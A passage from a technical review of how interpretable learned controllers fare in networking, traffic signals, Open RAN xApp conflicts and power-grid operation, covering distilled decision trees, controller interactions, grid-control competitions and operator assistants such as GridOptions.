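*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes Metis, a tool that uses VIPER's method to turn learned controllers for communication networks into decision trees. The paper applies it to Pensieve, the video-streaming controller that later did poorly on Puffer, and to AuTO, which schedules traffic in data centres. Pensieve's tree had up to 1,000 leaves before it was pruned to 200, and the pruned tree lost less than 0.6 percent of the neural network's performance. AuTO's tree lost less than 2 percent and made decisions about 27 times faster.

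Meng and colleagues also used the tree to repair a fault. Pensieve could choose among six video qualities but hardly ever chose two of the middle ones. On a steady connection that suited one of these, it chose that quality 0.4 percent of the time and otherwise switched between a lower and a higher one. The tree copied the fault, so they added more examples of the two neglected qualities to its training data, and the new tree did about 1 percent better than the network. Converting a network takes under 40 seconds, while retraining Pensieve could take days. But they found the fault without using the tree, by counting Pensieve's choices and testing it on steady connections.

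Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary trees used in Metis cannot faithfully represent a network with internal memory, because a tree uses only the current inputs. This limit matters for diagnosis because a controller needs that kind of memory to gradually identify which actuator has failed.

For traffic signals, researchers have mostly used formulas and short programs instead of trees. An early example is *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (Ault, Hanna and Sharon, 2019), whose controller reduced delays by up to 19.4 percent compared with common actuated signals. Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *SymLight*, searched for formulas directly, without a neural teacher. One of their results for a junction in Hangzhou is

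priority = L × D²

where L is how full the incoming lane is, and D is the share of the junction's vehicles that are in that lane and close enough to cross during one green light. A lane with L = 0.5 and D = 0.2 gets 0.02, while one with L = 0.3 and D = 0.4 gets 0.048. The emptier lane therefore has priority, because more of its cars are near the junction. The program adds up the priorities of all the movements that each green phase would allow and picks the highest total.

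In simulations of six road networks, SymLight's formulas gave shorter average travel times than every neural controller in the comparison. At the Hangzhou junction, the average was 90 seconds, compared with 103 for the best neural controller and 121 for MaxPressure, the written rule based on queue lengths. These results support Rudin's first premise for at least one control task.

*Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distills neural controllers into formulas. A language model proposes formulas, software checks them, and the search keeps those that score well on both travel time and agreement with the neural controller. At one Hangzhou junction, the formula agreed with the neural controller 93 percent of the time, and average travel time was 84 seconds, compared with 86 under the neural controller.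 Results varied considerably across 35 combinations of road network and traffic.

| Teacher | Agreement with the teacher | Average travel time saved compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 71% | 11.5% |
| FRAP | 63% | 11.8% |
| MPLight | 73% | 0.5% |
| TinyLight | 64% | −8.4% |
| EcoLight, keep the phase or move to the next | 84% | −18.1% |
| EcoLight, student may choose any phase | 48% | 22.7% |

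The formula that agreed most with its teacher also lost the most time. Xie and colleagues attribute this to small switching errors that accumulate, which is the problem VIPER tries to address. The comparison in the last row is partly unfair, because the student had more phases to choose from than EcoLight itself. But a separate test had a similar result. When the search rewarded only agreement, travel times were on average 14 percent longer than the teachers', and when it rewarded only travel time, they were 13 percent shorter. Fidelity to a network is therefore not a good main measure of a readable controller's quality.

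### How large a tree an operator can use

Researchers disagree widely about how large a readable decision tree can be. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) limits its trees to 16 leaves. Dmitruka and Freivalds consider 100 leaves small enough to inspect, and Meng and colleagues settled on 200.

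The right limit depends on what the operator wants to know. To find out why the grid tree took its last action, an operator only has to follow one path of at most 18 questions. At two seconds a question, that takes at most 36 seconds, and software could highlight the path. To predict what the tree will do if another line trips, the operator may have to read other branches too.

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), people took longer to answer questions about a set of rules when it had more lines or introduced more new concepts, but their accuracy hardly changed. The delay still matters for operators, whose time is limited. In a user study in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people worked through a set of decisions faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a small neural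 network. However, they only used the models to make decisions and did not have to diagnose faults in them.

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest evidence on reading a tree while doing something else. Participants built a house in the game Minecraft with a robot partner, as quickly as they could. The robot's policy consisted of trees with only four leaves each, which some participants could see on the screen. In a separate test with 48 people who only watched the game, explanations helped them understand the robot and predict its actions. During live play, novices benefited from some support but were prone to overload from the more detailed explanations, and experts did worse with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues conclude that for experts, the burden of paying attention to the explanations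 outweighed the benefit.

Practice with decision trees may help. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), people who were more familiar with them scored higher. However, teams with a black-box partner could still outperform teams with a readable one.

Nobody seems to have varied the size of a tree while people diagnosed a controller against a deadline, so the limits of 16, 100 and 200 leaves are all guesses. Operators might get more from a large tree by studying it before an emergency. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gives a slight hint of this, though it used spoken and written explanations instead of trees. Scores rose faster between sessions for the 24 people who received explanations than for the 14 who did not. The group with explanations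 scored lower on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

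## Why explained controllers can still interact in unexplained ways

Operators may not be able to diagnose a whole network even if every controller on it gives a faithful account of each decision or is simple enough to read. The Iberian blackout suggests this, because the operators had a good reason for every measure that damped the oscillations, but the same measures raised the voltage. A case small enough to work through by hand also shows that understanding each controller is not always enough to diagnose the system.

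### Two controllers that correct the same voltage

Let e be the gap between a measured voltage and its target. A controller subtracts 1.2 times this error at every step, so

e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2 e(t) = −0.2 e(t)

It overshoots a little, but the error shrinks to a fifth of its size each time. Now suppose another company connects an identical controller to the same part of the grid. Both read the same error at the same moment, and each subtracts 1.2 times that error:

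e(t+1) = e(t) − 2.4 e(t) = −1.4 e(t)

| Step | Error with one controller | Error with two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 3 | −0.008 | −2.74 |

After ten steps with two controllers, the error is about 29 times its original size. An operator who asks why either controller acted is told each time that the voltage was off target and the controller corrected it. A Shapley value would attribute the whole action to the voltage error. Both explanations are correct, but neither includes the other controller. Reading the two formulas separately doesn't help either, because each describes a controller that is stable on its own.

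The error grows because the controllers' gains add up. If n identical controllers each have a gain of k, together they multiply the error by 1 − nk at each step, so the error dies away only if nk is between 0 and 2. Anyone who knows that two controllers act on this voltage, each with a gain of 1.2, can quickly work out that nk is 2.4, which is too high. But no explanation of a single controller includes which other controllers act on the same voltage, because that depends on the installation.

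Testing controllers in pairs may not reveal that a larger group is unstable. If each controller has a gain of 0.8, one multiplies the error by 0.2, two by −0.6 and three by −1.4, so every pair is stable but all three together are unstable.

### What learning adds

These controllers follow a one-line written rule, so this kind of failure can occur without learning. Learning makes the relevant facts harder to obtain, however.

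A neural policy has no explicit gain parameter. Engineers can compute its gain from how steeply its output changes with the voltage, but the result differs from state to state, so two policies may be stable together at small errors and unstable at large ones. Retraining can also change the gain. If two vendors each retrain a controller and its gain rises from 0.9 to 1.2, each controller still passes its own test, because alone it multiplies the error by −0.2 instead of 0.1. Together they multiply it by −1.4 instead of −0.8, so the error grows instead of shrinking.

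A neural policy may respond to any of its inputs, so nobody has a short list of the variables through which two policies affect each other. These interactions can occur in familiar states, where a detector for unfamiliar inputs would not raise an alarm.

Learned controllers may also resemble each other more than human decision-makers do. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 GPT agents a routing tip. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Human groups given the same tip and warning stayed near an even split. Two other model families shifted in the same direction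 as the GPT agents, but less completely. Avoiding a road that others may take is sensible for one driver, but the reasoning fails when every driver follows it.

### Conflicts between applications in mobile networks

Mobile networks provide the best-documented real case, because the Open RAN architecture is designed to run separately supplied controllers together. Applications on the O-RAN Alliance's Open RAN platform, called xApps, can have competing goals. For example, one might save energy while another balances the load between cells.

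The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, illustrate each:

| Conflict | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two applications set the same parameter | A handover application and a coverage application both set a cell's transmit power |
| Indirect | One application's parameter affects a measure that another manages | The coverage application tilts an antenna, and more calls drop, which the handover application is meant to prevent |
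| Implicit | The effect follows a path that nobody has recorded | A load balancer moves users into neighbouring cells while an energy saver lowers those cells' power |

In the last example, many of the users who move get a weak signal and failed handovers. The load balancer's explanation would correctly cite a busy cell, and the energy saver's would correctly cite a chance to save power.

To detect conflicts, the platform keeps tables of which applications set each parameter, which parameters affect each performance measure, and which applications manage each measure. When a measure misses its target, the rule-based method that Wadud and colleagues describe looks up the latest parameter change and the application that made it. It then works roughly like this:

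1. If that application is the only one managing the measure, there is no conflict.
2. If the tables link the parameter to the measure, the conflict is direct when some application both sets the parameter and manages the measure, and otherwise indirect.
3. If the tables show no link, the conflict is implicit when no application owns the parameter. Otherwise there is no conflict.

The last rule can miss conflicts. If the tables do not link transmit power to the load balancer's measure, the method reports no conflict in the example above, because the energy saver owns that parameter. Yet Wadud and colleagues use this interaction to illustrate implicit conflicts. *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (2025) raises the related objection that existing methods assume people know all the conflicts in advance. Some papers on resolving conflicts leave detection to other work. One is *Confidence-Aware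 xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026), which deals with a coverage application and an energy saver that both set transmit power.

Wadud and colleagues propose replacing the rules with neural networks, because a cell can have more than 2,000 parameters and the number of possible conflicts grows quickly. In a simulation based on the positions of real cells in Dublin, the networks classified a conflict in about 0.12 milliseconds, while the rules took 0.41. Both times are far below the ten milliseconds of the platform's fastest control loops, so speed is not yet a strong reason to switch.

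On synthetic data with ten applications and a medium level of conflict, a basic graph network was 97.0 percent accurate. But a program that labeled every record "no conflict" would have been at least 93 percent accurate, because only 5 to 7 percent of the records contained a conflict. The network scored 66.6 percent on macro-F1, which gives rare conflicts the same weight as common outcomes. Rebalancing the training data raised this to 99.8 percent. But the labels came from the rules, so even a perfect score would only show that the network had learned the rules, including their gap.

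### Two tests on real radio equipment

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues come closest to the two-controller example in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025). They ran two readable applications on a 5G test network that divided its capacity between two groups of users, called slices. Every ten seconds, one application favoured a priority slice according to its share of the phones, and the other divided the capacity equally.

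With one phone in each slice, both formulas gave each slice 50 percent, so the difference between them didn't show. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the first formula gave that slice 58.3 percent, while the second still gave it 50 percent. The applications then kept overwriting each other's allocations. In one run, a phone's download speed swung between about 10 and 24 megabits per second.

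Over ten runs, the standard deviation of download speeds averaged 2.96 megabits per second. It averaged 0.65 when the platform gave the first application priority and rejected the other's conflicting commands. Anyone with both formulas could have predicted the disagreement, but probably not its effect, because a gap of eight percentage points does not by itself explain why a phone's speed more than doubled.

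In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) combined an application that managed slices with one that managed individual phones. The first moved capacity among three slices, which started with 34, 33 and 33 percent. The second was meant to guarantee one phone in each slice 40 percent of the cell's total capacity. These aims were incompatible because no slice could exceed 39 percent and the guarantees added up to 120 percent.

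Over 17 minutes, the detector logged 147 guarantees that exceeded a slice's share and 49 cases in which the guarantees exceeded the cell's capacity. These counts mostly reflect the experiment's design, since every round of guarantees broke both limits and the detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds. The experiment did not measure whether the phones' users would have noticed.

The detector also logged 11 episodes in which a slice's share kept changing, and classified them as implicit conflicts. Sinha and colleagues knew every rule and had a log of every command, but could not establish whether the applications' interaction had caused these episodes, because ordinary traffic that repeatedly crossed one of the first application's thresholds would have produced the same pattern. These episodes test the claim about explanations better than the larger counts do, because complete knowledge of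 each application was not enough to identify the cause.

### Methods aimed at the interaction

Engineers can test whether a controller contributed to an event by rerunning the event without it. In the two-controller example, the error dies away if either controller is removed and stays at 1 if both are removed. The controllers therefore cause the oscillation jointly, and neither is the faulty one. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes a graph-learning method that identifies the root-cause xApps in a conflict, but in a symmetrical case like the two-controller example, singling out either controller would be arbitrary.

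Removing one controller at a time can also fail to stop the problem. Four controllers, each with a gain of 0.8, multiply the error by −2.2. Any three of them still multiply it by −1.4, so the error keeps growing whichever one is removed. Testing every combination of 20 controllers would take about a million runs. Each run needs either a simulator that contains all the controllers or permission to switch some off on a live network, where the same conditions may not return.

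Engineers can calculate interaction values for controllers as well as for a model's inputs. If v is the size of the error after one step, the value for controllers A and B is

v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither) = 1.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 1 = 2.0

Each controller alone reduces the error by 0.8, but when both run, the error is 2.0 higher than their separate effects would suggest. Ordinary Shapley values would assign each controller an increase of 0.2, the average of the 0.8 it removes alone and the 1.2 it adds when the other is present. An operator would see both controllers as slightly harmful and miss that each is useful when run without the other. For 20 controllers, computing the separate and pairwise effects takes 211 runs, and including groups of three adds 1,140 more.

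Another approach is to model how the controlled system itself responds. In *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 simulated episodes with one base station and one phone, setting four parameters at random each time. They trained a model to predict performance from the parameters and used SHAP to find parameters that affect the same measure. They then drew a causal diagram from the results and estimated the size of each effect. For example, an extra decibel of transmit power raised spectral efficiency, the data carried per unit of bandwidth, by 0.0025 on average, while an extra megahertz of bandwidth lowered it by 0.0032. An operator could see from this that applications controlling power and bandwidth may work against each other.

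But SHAP showed almost no effect of bandwidth on download speed, where a clear one would be expected. Sharma and colleagues suspect that wide variation in transmit power masked it. As a result, their causal diagram has no arrow from bandwidth to speed, and an operator relying on it could overlook a conflict there. The simulation also ran no xApps. In the two-controller example, such a diagram would usefully show that both outputs affect the voltage, but not how strongly each controller reacts to it.

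All of these methods need a simulator or records that cover the controllers' combined effects. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) notes that checks made before deployment are only as good as the profiles and learned graphs behind them. Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *ZODIAC*, point out that vendors rarely test their xApps together and that neural networks prevent engineers from deriving the dangerous conditions by analysis. Their method uses only records of each application running alone:

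1. Train several neural networks to imitate each application and several more to predict the mobile network's response.
2. Train another model to generate realistic sequences of network states.
3. Search for starting conditions and user movements that would produce the most conflict, with a penalty where the imitations disagree.

Without the penalty, the search would favour conditions where the models are wrong. In simulation, the method's top 20 suggestions included real conflicts at a rate over 20 percent higher than those of other search methods. Its ranking of conflicts had a correlation of about 0.48 with their true ranking, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods. That is good enough to choose which scenarios to test first, but not to declare a combination safe. Engineers also have to define in advance what counts as a conflict, so the method cannot detect harm that nobody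 thought to measure.

### Coordinating the controllers instead

A coordinator can prevent an interaction even if nobody has explained it. In the voltage example, it could let only one controller act, or limit their total correction to the size of the error. Sultana and colleagues gave one application fixed priority, which worked but meant ignoring the other's goal. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) instead uses a scheduler, which Sharma and colleagues describe as a learned policy that decides which xApps may run. An operator would then also have to understand the scheduler.

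A coordinator also works only for commands that pass through it. *COMIX* (2025) includes conflicts between applications on separate platforms that control neighbouring parts of the network. The O-RAN Alliance's *74 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since July 2024* announces a first technical report on conflict mitigation, which covers only conflicts between xApps. Coordination would be harder still in a power grid, because many of its controllers belong to different companies.

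*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of language-model agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. In one setting, the agents worked for researchers who shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64 percent.

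Missing information caused only some of the failures. In a simulated clinic, some patients' details arrived over several calls. When the Opus 5 team failed to book one of these patients in time and the case was urgent, the agent handling the patient had all the relevant facts by its last action 57 percent of the time. Letting the agents message each other didn't reliably help. For four of the five models, teams without messaging did as well or better.

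Specific changes to procedure worked better. In a group-ordering task, agents often checked out before reading a message with another user's request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes, 45.5 percent met the request without a change in procedure, and 73.1 percent did with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

The appointment-booking study shows that agents can each act reasonably for their own users, exchange information and still do badly as a group. But booking appointments is very different from controlling voltage, and nobody in the study had to diagnose a failure from explanations.

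### People diagnosing several agents

Direct evidence about operators is hard to find, and the nearest experiment involves software developers. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 12 developers to diagnose failed runs of a system in which one language-model agent directs four others that search the web, handle files, and write and run code. Each developer had 20 minutes to diagnose one case with the ordinary chronological log and 20 minutes to diagnose another with a tool that summarises the overall plan, the actions under it and the individual operations.

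| | Chronological log | Layered summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures that all three people examining the case reported | 20% | 58% |

The summaries helped most with faulty plans and skipped steps, which are hard to see in a list of individual operations. In an earlier interview, one developer said that studying an agent in isolation may not be very informative, because later actions can make up for one that failed. The result therefore supports explaining the whole system more than explaining each agent.

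However, the study had no list of true failures, so some of the additional reports may have been wrong. The tool also marked failed steps, which could account for much of the agreement between participants. Operators would have far less than 20 minutes in a fast disturbance. The system also had a central agent directing it, unlike two controllers that have no information about each other.

*Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) studied how people help a single robot recover from a fault. People found significantly more accurate solutions when the explanation described the robot's surroundings as well as the failed action. Describing only the failed action did not help significantly more than giving no explanation. An operator watching several controllers might also need to know what else was acting on the voltage, though a study with one robot is only indirect evidence.

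Even an explanation designed for several agents can leave out how they interact. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) tested explanations of why a team of robots could not carry out a proposed plan. The earlier method used for comparison could miss that a task required robots to cooperate, and it reported only the plan's first failure.

### Ruling out suspects

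Explanations of single controllers can still shorten the search for an interaction. *XAI4C* (Varshney, Puligheddu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using explainable AI to detect conflicts between xApps. Suppose a voltage oscillates in an area with 20 controllers. A controller can be part of the feedback loop only if it responds to the oscillation, directly or through something the oscillation affects. If accurate explanations show that 15 of the controllers were following a timetable or a price, five remain, and the number of pairs to simulate falls from 190 to 10. At 30 seconds per simulation, testing the pairs takes five minutes instead of 95.

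If a controller's output stayed constant during a voltage oscillation, the action log is enough to show that the controller did not drive the oscillation. Explanations add most when a controller's output changed, because the log does not show whether the controller was responding to the voltage.

Explanations can also lead operators to rule out a controller that is contributing to a failure. In the mobile network example, the energy saver's explanation would probably mention power consumption but not failed handovers. An operator investigating the handovers might therefore dismiss the energy saver, although it is half of the cause. The explanation covers what the controller responds to, but the operator also needs to know what its actions affect.

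A local explanation would be more useful if it included a prediction. In the voltage example, each controller's display could show that its correction should take the error from 1 to −0.2. If the error instead reached −1.4, the operator would know after one step that the controller's own action did not account for the result. But a single controller would produce the same reading if the grid had become twice as sensitive to its corrections. The operator could distinguish these cases using the other controller's log, if they knew that controller existed and its owner shared the log in time.

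## AI assistants for grid dispatchers and warnings of their own failure

A controller could also help its operator by warning, before anything fails, that it is running out of good actions. Contestants built such controllers for a 2021 edition of Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition series that the French transmission company RTE started in 2019. Some of the organisers have since worked on assistants for real control rooms.

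### The competitions and their simulator

Contestants submit a controller, which the series calls an agent, to run a simulated grid for a week or more. The simulator, Grid2Op, is an open-source program from RTE that advances in five-minute steps. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes its rules. At each step the agent receives the state of the whole grid, including the flow on every line, each generator's output, each load's consumption and how everything is connected. It can switch a line in or out, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change the output of generators. Switching costs almost nothing, while changing generation is expensive. The agent may simulate an action's effect on the current state before taking it, but it has no access to future demand, weather or faults.

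The central quantity is line loading, ρ, the flow on a line divided by its thermal limit. If ρ stays above 1 for too long (15 minutes, for example), the line disconnects automatically and its flow moves to other lines, which may then overload. The agent must wait hours before reconnecting the line. The run ends in failure as soon as any load or generator is cut off.

Grid2Op itself handles voltage and balances generation and demand, so an agent can win without being able to prevent a failure like the Iberian blackout.

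| Edition | Substations | Winner | High-placed entries that chose actions without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Two reinforcement-learning agents | – |
| 2020, first | 36 | Reinforcement learning with a graph network | – |
| 2020, second: line attacks | 36 | Neural network trained by evolutionary search | Fifth |
| 2020, second: changing energy mix | 118 | The same team | Second |
| 2021, "with trust" | 36 | Learned modules combined with simulation | Second |
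| 2022 | 118 | AlphaZero, a learned tree search | Second and third |
| 2023 | 118 | Reinforcement learning combined with an optimiser | – |

Expert systems, which rely on written rules and simulation, did surprisingly well. In the second 2020 edition, one simulated an ordered list of 200 switching actions and scored 49.32, close behind the winner's 51.06. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the learned agents among the leaders also simulated their best candidate actions before choosing one. In such a design, the final choice has a readable reason, such as the lowest predicted loading, and only the neural network's selection of candidates remains opaque.

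In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) achieved the best result on the smallest grid, which has 14 substations, the size that Dmitruka and Freivalds used for their distilled tree. They adapted AlphaZero, which simulates many sequences of actions and explores the promising ones further. Their agent survived 98.43 percent of the time steps, compared with 91.80 percent for the best version of an earlier method and 10.5 percent for an agent that did nothing.

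The 98.43 percent is the average portion of a four-week scenario completed (7,937 of 8,064 steps), not the share of scenarios completed. If the failed scenarios ended halfway through on average, about 3 percent of all scenarios ended in a blackout. The average also uses the best point in each training run. Training took about 40 million steps, compared with about 100,000 for the earlier method. The agent could only switch equipment, not change generation.

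Even without a trained network to guide it, the search averaged 7,220 steps at its best. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may come more from search and physical rules than from the learned policy. If so, diagnosis might be easier than with a plain neural policy, because an operator could inspect the futures the search simulated and the ones it rejected.

In the same paper, agents that observed only line loads learned fastest and performed as well as agents with complete measurements. That makes sense in a simulator that controls voltage automatically, but on a real grid such an agent would miss a voltage problem.

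### The 2021 competition "with trust"

The 2021 edition tested each agent on 24 week-long scenarios. An opponent program disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, for two to eight hours. Besides running the grid, the agent could send an alarm that named one of three regions as the source of trouble.

The organisers describe the design in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). They worried that frequent alarms would exhaust an operator, but also that an operator who rarely received alarms would be out of touch when the automation needed help. They therefore gave each agent an attention budget. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered at 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent that had used up its budget had to wait 16 hours before it could send another alarm.

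An alarm was valid only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. Any later, and an operator would have no time to study the problem. Any earlier, and the warning would be too unspecific. The alarm score for each scenario was:

- 100 if the agent avoided failure;
- −200 if it failed without a valid alarm;
- 100 × [1 − ((m − 35)/25)²] × F if it failed after a valid alarm.

Here m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure, and F is 1 if the agent named the right region and 0.67 if it did not. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its reported scores match the formula with it.) An alarm that came 45 minutes before the failure but named the wrong region earned about 56 points. The alarm score counted for 30 percent of the total, and the cost of running the grid for 70 percent.

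The winning agent, Xd_silly, got through 16 of the 24 scenarios and sent a valid alarm in five of the eight it failed. The runner-up also failed eight and sent a valid alarm in four. The winner looked up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve an overload. An operator who receives such an alarm therefore knows that the agent has searched for a remedy and not found one.

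Five valid warnings out of eight overstates how well the winner did. The reported scores imply that only one of the five alarms named the right region, which is no better than guessing among three. Marot and colleagues think the timing of two of the five was partly luck, because the agent had run out of alarm budget and would probably have sent another alarm if it could. The winner also sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over roughly 132 simulated days. Five of those were valid warnings, and some of the others probably flagged real dangers that the agent then escaped.

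In the three failures without a valid warning, the alarm came only ten minutes before the collapse, often right after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line. Nobody could have predicted a random attack, but an agent could have warned beforehand that the grid would not survive one.

An agent can become hardest to follow when its operator most needs to follow it, as the runner-up did in one January scenario. It sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure, which left it no budget for more. It then made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its normal layout, and Marot and colleagues could find no plan behind them. An operator who took over at the end would have faced a failing grid in an unfamiliar layout.

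They concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet. No operators took part in the competition, so the results show when the agents sent alarms but not whether operators could have used those alarms.

### The same alarm on a passive and a capable agent

Marot and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the alarm was separate from the agent. They wrote a simple rule that sends an alarm if one line is out of service and another is overloaded, and attached it both to an agent that never acts and to a capable expert system that simulates many actions before choosing one. Both agents eventually failed in all 24 month-long scenarios, so there were 24 failures to predict for each agent. A second version of the rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack.

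| Alarm rule | Valid warnings, passive agent | Valid warnings, capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| As above, plus simulated line losses | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The proposed explanation is that the passive agent fails for simple reasons. Once one line is out and another is overloaded, nothing will relieve the overload, so collapse is almost inevitable. The capable agent can often fix that problem, and when it does fail, the cause is less obvious and the rule does not check for it.

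This suggests that better controllers' failures are harder to see coming. The first row is weak evidence for that, because if the two sets of scenarios were independent, a gap as large as 14 against 10 would arise by chance about four times in ten. The gap in the second row would arise by chance only about one time in 40.

The attention budget explains part of the gap. The capable agent recovers from many alarming states, and each one uses up an alarm that it may need later. Suppose that, after a line loss and an overload, a passive agent fails nine times out of ten and a capable one recovers nine times out of ten. The same alarm is then right 90 percent of the time for the passive agent and 10 percent for the capable one, even though the warning sign is equally visible in both cases. Real operators also have limited attention, so the problem is not just an artifact of the scoring.

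The capable agent in this experiment was an expert system, not a learned controller. The result therefore concerns the agent's skill, and would apply to any automation that handles the easy problems by itself.

A much larger set of failures suggests the same conclusion, and this one includes learned agents. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) ran three agents on the 118-substation grid, each 16,620 times, and collected about 40,000 failures. They then used a clustering program to sort the failures by the state of the grid five minutes before the run ended.

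| | Passive agent | Learned agent | Improved learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that failed | 99% | 70% | 69% |
| Failures in the "disconnected lines" group | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Failures in the "changed topology" group | 10% | 61% | 58% |

In the "disconnected lines" group, the most loaded line averaged 143 percent of its limit and about four lines were out, so anyone watching the grid would have seen the trouble. In the "changed topology" group, the most loaded line averaged only 103 percent and fewer than one line was out, but five or six substations had been rearranged. Most of the learned agents' failures therefore came from states that had looked only mildly stressed five minutes earlier.

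Part of this pattern is expected, because an agent that rearranges substations will usually have rearranged some by the time it fails. The groups also describe the state of the grid rather than the cause of the failure, so the rearrangements may have caused the collapse or only delayed it. Neither caveat explains the low line loading, which matters most to an operator looking for signs of trouble.

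Lehna and colleagues also trained a program to predict failures. It distinguished states that led to failure from states that did not with 87 percent accuracy, and did equally well on a separate set of scenarios. Its predictions were less certain further ahead, and twenty-five minutes before a failure, its average estimate of the grid's chance of survival was still 38 percent. The agent in control was one of the more useful inputs, since a state that one agent can handle may lead to failure under another. An operator who had learned the warning signs under one controller might have to relearn them after an upgrade.

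The 87 percent accuracy figure comes from test data in which half the states led to failure. If only one in 100 stressed states led to failure, a predictor that was 87 percent accurate on both failing and non-failing states would give about 15 false warnings for every correct one.

The two experiments make it plausible that a more capable controller's remaining failures have fainter warning signs. They do not show that operators find those failures harder to diagnose, because neither experiment had operators diagnose them. The second alarm rule also produced more warnings for both agents, so better alarms can recover some of the warnings lost with a more capable controller. Such a controller also fails less often, and an operator might reasonably accept less obvious failures in exchange.

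In later versions of the simulator, agents flag overloads that could follow an unpredictable line disconnection, according to the Grid2Op documentation. They no longer have to predict when the opponent will attack, and the program evaluates their alerts once per attack. The scoring code for the 2023 competition, also in Grid2Op (2023), combines these alerts with operating cost and renewable energy use.

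### GridOptions at TenneT

Grid companies do not seem ready to hand control to such agents. In a presentation, Marot (2022), who works at RTE, argued that the agents would not be deployed autonomously and that operators would not trust them. The alternative is an assistant that leaves the decision to a person. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero (2022)*, for example, describes a demonstration based on the 2022 winner. When the grid enters an unsafe state, the program searches for several remedies, checks whether the grid could survive losing another component after each one, and lets the operator choose.

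In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) report that operators mostly look for remedies by hand, drawing on experience, and test them in a simulation program. An AI assistant would replace this work. Marot and colleagues warn that its persuasive recommendations could gradually erode operators' expertise, with potentially catastrophic consequences when the assistant fails.

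The Dutch grid company TenneT already has an assistant, GridOptions, in its control room. It looks for overloads expected over the next 24 hours and proposes ways to switch equipment to prevent them. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions covered only eight substations and was too slow for anything but day-ahead planning, but had shown that simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 percent.

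*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators use the tool. An operator first chooses a forecast and reviews the expected results of the default plan, including congested hours and overloaded lines. The operator then adds the tool's alternative strategies to the same table, compares them, and checks the predicted flows for the most promising one. A drawing of the substation shows the exact switching actions, but operators sometimes skipped it because they already knew what to switch.

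GridOptions presents evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This gives the operator a reason to compare the options, and an engineer can check the predicted grid flows. The tool finds its options with an optimisation method that searches for good but varied solutions. As described, it is closer to the optimisers discussed earlier than to a neural policy, so its success is little evidence of whether operators could follow a learned controller.

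The tool's eight users, all senior operators, took part in the evaluation. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered questions about trust. Three later did more open-ended tasks and rated the tool's usability and the workload.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0.0 | 3 |

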